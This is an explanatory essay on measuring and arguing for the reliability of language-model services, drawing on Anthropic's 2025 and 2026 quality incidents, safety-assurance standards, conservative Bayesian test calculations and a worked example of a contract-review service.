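The second fault came from a configuration error on one type of hardware. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about four days and Sonnet 4 for about nine.

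The history of the third bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that the most likely token occasionally disappeared from the list of candidates when the temperature was zero. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to numerical precision. Claude's servers divide the work of choosing the next token among several chips, and some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers while others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens as most likely. The engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

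The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. A bug in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The results also depended on which operations ran before or after, and whether debugging tools were on. As with Gray's "Heisenbugs", the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to the exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

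### Why evaluations and canaries missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers spot-check answers, and released changes to small canary groups first. It says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

Noise in benchmark scores can hide a rare fault. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a model that scores about 70% has a standard error of two percentage points. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, even if every affected answer is wrong. A test that bypassed the live routing system would not have triggered the first fault.

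Anthropic doesn't explain in detail why the canaries missed the faults, but the faults suggest some reasons. The increase on 29 August came from a routine load-balancing change rather than a new model, whose answers someone would have compared with the old model's. When complaints rose sharply that day, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the change. The compiler bug depended on how many requests a server processed together, and a small canary group may not reproduce those numbers.

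Diagnosis was slowed by Anthropic's privacy rules, which limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they kept engineers from examining the failures they needed to reproduce. Each fault also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the decline seemed random and inconsistent from the reports.

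Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on production systems. It also added pre-deployment checks for unexpected characters and began work on tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy. The continuous evaluations address the routing error most directly, provided they are routed the same way as users' requests. If engineers had only compared each server with its own past results, they might have found no change, because the fault was in which requests each server received.

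### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another account of declining quality, this time in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the models:

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less reasoning for everyone who kept the default |
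| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness after a break of more than an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Lower coding quality |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change, and they soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and it eventually reversed the change.

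The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer to why it made each edit. Engineers meant to delete the old reasoning once, to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, but the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but had less and less of the reasoning behind its choices, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

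The bug passed human and automated code reviews, automated tests and internal use at Anthropic. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

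The third change was a system prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7. During the investigation, engineers removed the system prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

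A drop in one evaluation out of many could be chance, but finding the same drop in two models makes that less likely. A drop this small is also easy to miss. If the 3% means a fall from 70% to 67%, detecting it with 80% power takes about 3,800 independent tasks for each version of the prompt. Running the same tasks on both versions reduces that number, though probably not to the size of a small test suite.

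Users had noticed the problems much earlier. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the analysis, but that the symptoms fit the three causes. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by the company's response to complaints.

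Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to test the effect of each line. It will gradually roll out any change that could reduce quality, with a waiting period. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code. OpenAI had also moved more staff to the public version of its tool during the Codex investigation six months earlier. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user said the instruction to write less was still in the prompt after Anthropic announced its removal. Whether or not the user was right, the claim is a reason to check the log after a rollback.

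### What the two incidents have in common

In both cases, three problems overlapped, and each affected a different group of users on a different schedule. Together they looked like a general decline, and complaints were at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Separate figures for each server type, software version and kind of session would have shown several distinct declines, each with a clear starting date.

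Several of the triggers were unrelated to the text of the request. Some questions failed because they reached the wrong type of server, or because the user had taken a long break during the session. Test prompts cover such conditions only if testers also vary the server, the load and the session history. The operational profile of a deployed system therefore has to include these conditions along with the documents and questions.

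The faults also lay outside the models' weights. In 2025 they were in the servers and the software that chooses tokens, and in 2026 they were in the product built on top of the API, which was itself unaffected. Continuous tests of the API, even on live servers, would have missed all three of the 2026 changes. The contract service therefore needs tests that upload a file as a customer would and check the answer that appears on the screen.

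Neither account reports how many answers were wrong. Anthropic could report the share of requests sent to the wrong servers because routing leaves a record, but measuring the share of those requests that failed as a result requires grading the answers.

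## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Regulators have long approved software whose failure rate nobody could measure. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes two approaches. Western aviation authorities require manufacturers to show that they followed demanding development practices, such as those in the DO-178C guideline, but don't require statistical proof that the software meets their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of "production excellence" and for independent checks, including statistical testing. The nuclear systems usually have less extreme targets because a reactor has several layers of protection.

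Careful development doesn't guarantee a good result. Bishop and his co-authors point out that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, writes that nobody had shown that following a development-process model correlates reliably with product quality. The best results he knew of still left about one defect per 25,000 lines of code.

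### What carries over to a language model

| Evidence | Conventional software | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled development | Engineers trace each requirement to code and tests | Works for the surrounding software and the release procedure, but not for the model's weights |
| Analysis of the design | Reviewers can sometimes prove that a kind of fault is absent | Works for file limits, permissions and fallbacks |
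| Independent review | Outsiders check the code and the tests | Outsiders can check the test sample, the grader and the argument |
| Operating history | Can build up for years on one version | Builds up only until the next update |
| Assurance case | Connects all the evidence to a claim | Works, but has to rely more on testing |

Developers can still analyze part of the system's design if they put simple software around the model. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that makers of self-driving cars do this with safety monitors, which may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify them by ordinary methods. In the contract service, such a monitor could be a program that counts the pages before and after processing. It can rule out missing pages but not a misread clause.

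An assurance case is a written argument that starts from a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Suppose the claim is that the service misreads fewer than 1% of medium contracts. The owner would have to show that the test contracts resemble real ones, that the grader catches most wrong answers, that customers get the version that was tested, and that every page reaches the model. Reviewers then look for defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong. For example, an unannounced update from the provider would defeat the claim that customers get the tested version.

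*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) has a separate branch for reviewing the impact and risk of each change proposed after deployment. Pan and colleagues likewise argue that the evidence in a "reliability case" expires when the model, the document collection or the tools change.

### What the standards require

The standards for AI in safety functions are mostly unfinished. The scope of the draft third edition of IEC 61508, published by the British standards body BSI, divides AI software into technology classes. The standard will apply to class I as it stands, but to class II only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is also unfinished. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* lists the third part, which gives examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

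An earlier technical report, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), offers guidance on using AI inside safety functions and on using conventional safety functions to guard an AI system. In aviation, EUROCAE's *WG 114* lists its machine-learning standard, ED-324, as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Carmakers have more guidance. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800, which guides developers in building a convincing safety argument for AI in vehicles, and UL 4600, which gives reviewers a structure for scrutinising the evidence. Neither these documents nor the drafts are written for a contract service, which performs no safety function, but its owner can still use an assurance case.

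### Combining prior confidence with clean tests

The zero-failure rule does not use anything a developer knows before testing. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". It then calculates the result from the least favourable full set of probabilities that fits this belief.

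Zhao, Salako and colleagues worked out what that belief is. When no test has failed, it puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above the limit that the developer wants to claim. A system just above the limit is the most dangerous possibility because it breaks the claim but is still quite likely to pass the tests. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the rate it refers to, p the claimed limit and n the number of clean tests, then

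confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 requests, and that out of 1,000 possible services, 900 fail once in 10,000 requests and 100 fail just over once in 1,000. After 830 tests, about 828 of the services within the limit and 44 of those over it would have no failures. A service that passes all 830 tests therefore has a 95% chance (828/872) of being within the limit.

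| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean tests needed to claim 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Not used (zero-failure rule) | 2,995 |

In the last row, confidence means that a system over the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing, whereas in the other rows it is the probability that the system is within the limit.

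The reduction in testing depends on where the 90% prior confidence comes from. Zhao and his co-authors suggest looking at what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, met their goal. If nine of the contract service's last ten releases met theirs, the true fraction could plausibly be as low as 61%. With 61% prior confidence, the service would need about 2,800 clean tests, almost as many as with no prior. No number of clean tests can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, because the stated prior belief gives no reason to expect a lower rate.

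The method can also give optimistic answers if it is misapplied. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that a starting belief is cautious only relative to a particular question. The worst starting belief for a limit on the failure rate is not the worst one for predicting a month without failures, so reusing it can give an optimistic answer. They also note that small departures from independence between tests can matter a lot, which is a concern when several questions are about the same contract. Their 2026 study found that even cautious calculations can be too optimistic when records lack enough detail about past failures. The contract service should therefore record what kind of error each failure was.

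### Doubt about the argument itself

A reliability argument may simply be wrong, and early in a system's life this possibility can outweigh everything else. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a short formula. If a developer is confident with probability P that the failure rate is at most q_L, and sure that it is no worse than q_H, then

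chance that the next request fails ≤ P × q_L + (1 − P) × q_H

Suppose we are 95% confident that the contract service meets its limit of one severe failure in 365,000 requests, but the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if the argument is mistaken. The bound on the failure rate is then about 1 in 19,000. Almost all of it comes from the 5% doubt, so a stricter claim with the same confidence would hardly change it. Operating without failures lowers the bound only slowly. In the paper's example, a developer who starts with 80% confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 failure-free uses to justify a bound of 1 in 10,000.

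### Earning a stronger claim in stages

With a staged release, the owner serves a few requests, checks the answers, and uses the clean record to justify serving more. Bishop and his co-authors calculated in 2022 how fast such a release can grow. They start from the probability that the system has no faults at all and find the least favourable chance that the next stage will also be clean. For 95% confidence in the next stage, the requirements are:

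| Length of the next stage, relative to all clean use so far | Prior probability of no faults |
|---|---|
| One-fifth | 50% |
| Half | 72% |
| Equal | 82% |
| Five times | 92% |

At 82%, the total can double at each stage. After 1,000 clean requests, the contract service could serve another 1,000, then 2,000, then 4,000.

No language model is free of faults, but the calculation still works approximately if failures are so rare that they add almost no risk during the next stage. Suppose the owner is 82% confident that severe failures are rarer than one in a million. At a rate of one in a million, the chance of a severe failure over 10,000 requests is 1%, so the approximation is reasonable up to about 10,000 requests, which is one day of the service's full traffic. A longer release would need stronger prior evidence or the exact formula.

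Someone also has to check every answer, because a severe failure that nobody notices would count as a success. At the earlier price of $30 an answer, lawyers would charge $240,000 to check the first 8,000. The stages are measured in requests, so they pass faster as traffic grows. A stage of 4,000 requests lasts four days at 1,000 a day and less than ten hours at full traffic.

A single severe failure invalidates the argument, since it proves that the system has a fault. The method of Zhao and his co-authors can allow for failures, but in their example of a self-driving car with one fatal accident, it required 3.4 times as many miles as a standard Bayesian calculation. This is because the partial belief doesn't rule out that a good car is almost perfect, in which case the accident is strong evidence that this car isn't a good one.

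Staged release limits how many people are exposed while uncertainty is greatest, but the first users still take a risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes how large-scale use of self-driving cars is hard to justify while their safety is uncertain, even though only large-scale use can resolve that uncertainty. It proposes basing the deployment decision on a combination of validation, engineering rigour, feedback after release and safety culture. A contract service can start more easily because it can run stored contracts through the model without exposing any customer to risk.

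### After an update or a change of users

Old evidence still counts after an update if there is good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Zhao and his co-authors extended their method to this case. In the example above, suppose the old version passed 830 clean tests and the limit remains 1 in 1,000:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean tests needed on the new version |
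|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 242 |
| 90% | 1,455 |
| 80% | 2,190 |

At 80%, the new version needs far more tests than the old one did, because the developer's 90% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 was about the old version. That confidence extends to the new version only through the developer's weaker belief that it is no worse. Testing the old version more doesn't necessarily help. If it had passed 10,000 tests instead of 830, the last row would rise to about 2,990, because the worst case would then be that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one isn't.

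For a language model, even 80% may be hard to justify, because retraining can move failures to different questions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a procedure for agents that revise their own prompts, tools or memory. Developers freeze the proposed update and collect fresh test data. They adopt the update only if it improves at least one goal chosen in advance, does not meaningfully worsen any protected ability, and passes governance checks and a limited canary release. The contract service could use this procedure with accuracy on each length band as a protected ability.

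A change of users can weaken old evidence as much as a change of model. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer, when fewer situations are hazardous. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. A new client's contracts might well cause the contract service to fail more often than the old clients' did. If the new contracts differ only in how many fall in each length band, the service can reweight its existing results. If they come from another legal system, it needs new tests.

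### Claims that software is "proven in use"

Some vendors skip these calculations and point to years of trouble-free operation. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case, in which a client wants to use an operating system for critical software and has logs of about 100 million hours without failure. Nominally, that is more than enough for the intended integrity level, SIL 3, but they warn that just putting such numbers into the formula generally won't work.

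It can be hard to decide what counts as one test. An operating system keeps information in memory from startup to shutdown, so only a complete session can count as one independent run, and the exact sequence of inputs in a session hardly ever recurs. Past records can also miss hidden dependencies. In one assessment, a developer was sure that a program did not rely on GPS, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Records from places with normal reception would never have exposed the dependency.

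Language models have similar difficulties. Anthropic's incidents showed that the server, the load and the length of the user's break can affect the answer. A long session is also closer to one run than to many independent runs.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require perfect failure detection, which complaints don't provide. Suppose a provider reports 300,000 requests without a complaint about a severe error. If customers complain about only one in 20 severe errors, those requests are equivalent to about 15,000 checked ones and support an upper limit on the severe error rate of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The third edition of IEC 61508 will include new wording, explanations and examples on "proven in use", according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

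### Whether to quote a number at all

Ladkin argues that developers should stop claiming ultra-low rates of dangerous failure, because testing can't demonstrate them and neither can a rigorous process or mathematical proof. He accepts, though, that mathematical methods eliminate whole classes of errors. He writes that when an organisation claims less than one accident per million hours, he and his colleagues look for mistakes in the argument and always find some.

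Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows how an unrealistic failure rate for software can lead engineers to improve the wrong part. In his example, a system fails if part C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails 1 time in 100 and C fails 1 time in 100,000. Engineers commonly give the software an implausibly low failure rate, such as 10^−31, which makes C seem the most likely cause of system failure. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the software, and the failures are independent, the software and backup fail together about 1 time in 10,000. That is ten times as often as C, so engineers should improve the software or the backup first. An estimate within a factor of ten is enough to reach this conclusion.

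Ashmore's argument is convincing where measurement is feasible, and he acknowledges that it often isn't. Ladkin's objection concerns much lower rates than most language-model products need. At the contract service's traffic, even the limit of one severe failure in 365,000 requests allows about one every 876 hours. The service should therefore quote numbers, but only those its tests can support.

A narrower domain makes such numbers easier to defend. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that no finite set of fixes can make a model reliable at every possible task. But they argue that a deployed product works in a "patch", where the kinds of inputs, users, sources, rules and acceptance criteria are fixed over a stated period. For example, contracts from one jurisdiction are a different patch from contracts from several. Within a patch, they expect a limited number of kinds of failure, which developers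 can find and fix.

They assume the catalogue is limited, but they estimate that finding five more, rarer kinds of failure takes about 15 times as many observed failures. If the contract service had built its catalogue from one month's 441 failures, the next five kinds would take about 15 months of traffic to appear, even if someone graded every answer. Narrowing the domain makes the measured rate more meaningful, but it doesn't rule out a failure that the tests never triggered.

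### A decision for the contract service

The earlier tests of 1,000 contracts from each length band support different decisions:

| Contracts | Failures in 1,000 tests | Supported claim, with 95% confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | Below 0.47% | Answer automatically |
| Medium | 3 | Below 0.77% | Answer automatically, but send conflicting answers to a lawyer |
| Very long | 30 | Below about 4% | A lawyer answers every question |

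The first two claims are within the 1% limit for each band. They apply only to the version tested and to English commercial contracts like those in the test.

The service can't yet claim to meet its overall limit of 0.2%. Supporting that claim would take about 54,000 tests, or about 21,000 if the service stopped giving automatic answers on very long contracts. It also can't claim to meet its limit for severe failures, which would take 1.09 million clean tests. Conservative Bayesian inference could reduce that number to about 303,000, but only with 90% prior confidence that the true rate is ten times lower than that limit, and nothing in the service's record justifies that confidence. Until it has better evidence, the service should tell customers to have a lawyer check any answer that could change a legal or financial decision.

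Sending every very long contract to a lawyer exceeds the 2% limit on refusals, so the owner has to change the target openly and handle these contracts through a separate, lawyer-reviewed service. At the earlier prices, the reviews cost $24,000 a day, more than the $15,000 a day in expected losses they are meant to prevent. On average cost alone, using two models and reviewing only the contracts on which they disagree would be better. But the estimate that this leaves 0.9% of very long contracts with an undetected error rests on assumed error patterns, and nobody has tested it on the service's contracts.

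The full reviews can provide that test if the lawyers answer before they see the models' answers, because each review then also shows whether the two-model system would have let an error through. If the system's true rate of undetected errors were 0.3%, about 1,200 contracts, or 12 days of reviews, would probably be enough to show that the rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 0.9%, the test would take about 81,000 contracts, or more than two years, so the owner would have to improve the system first or keep paying for full review.
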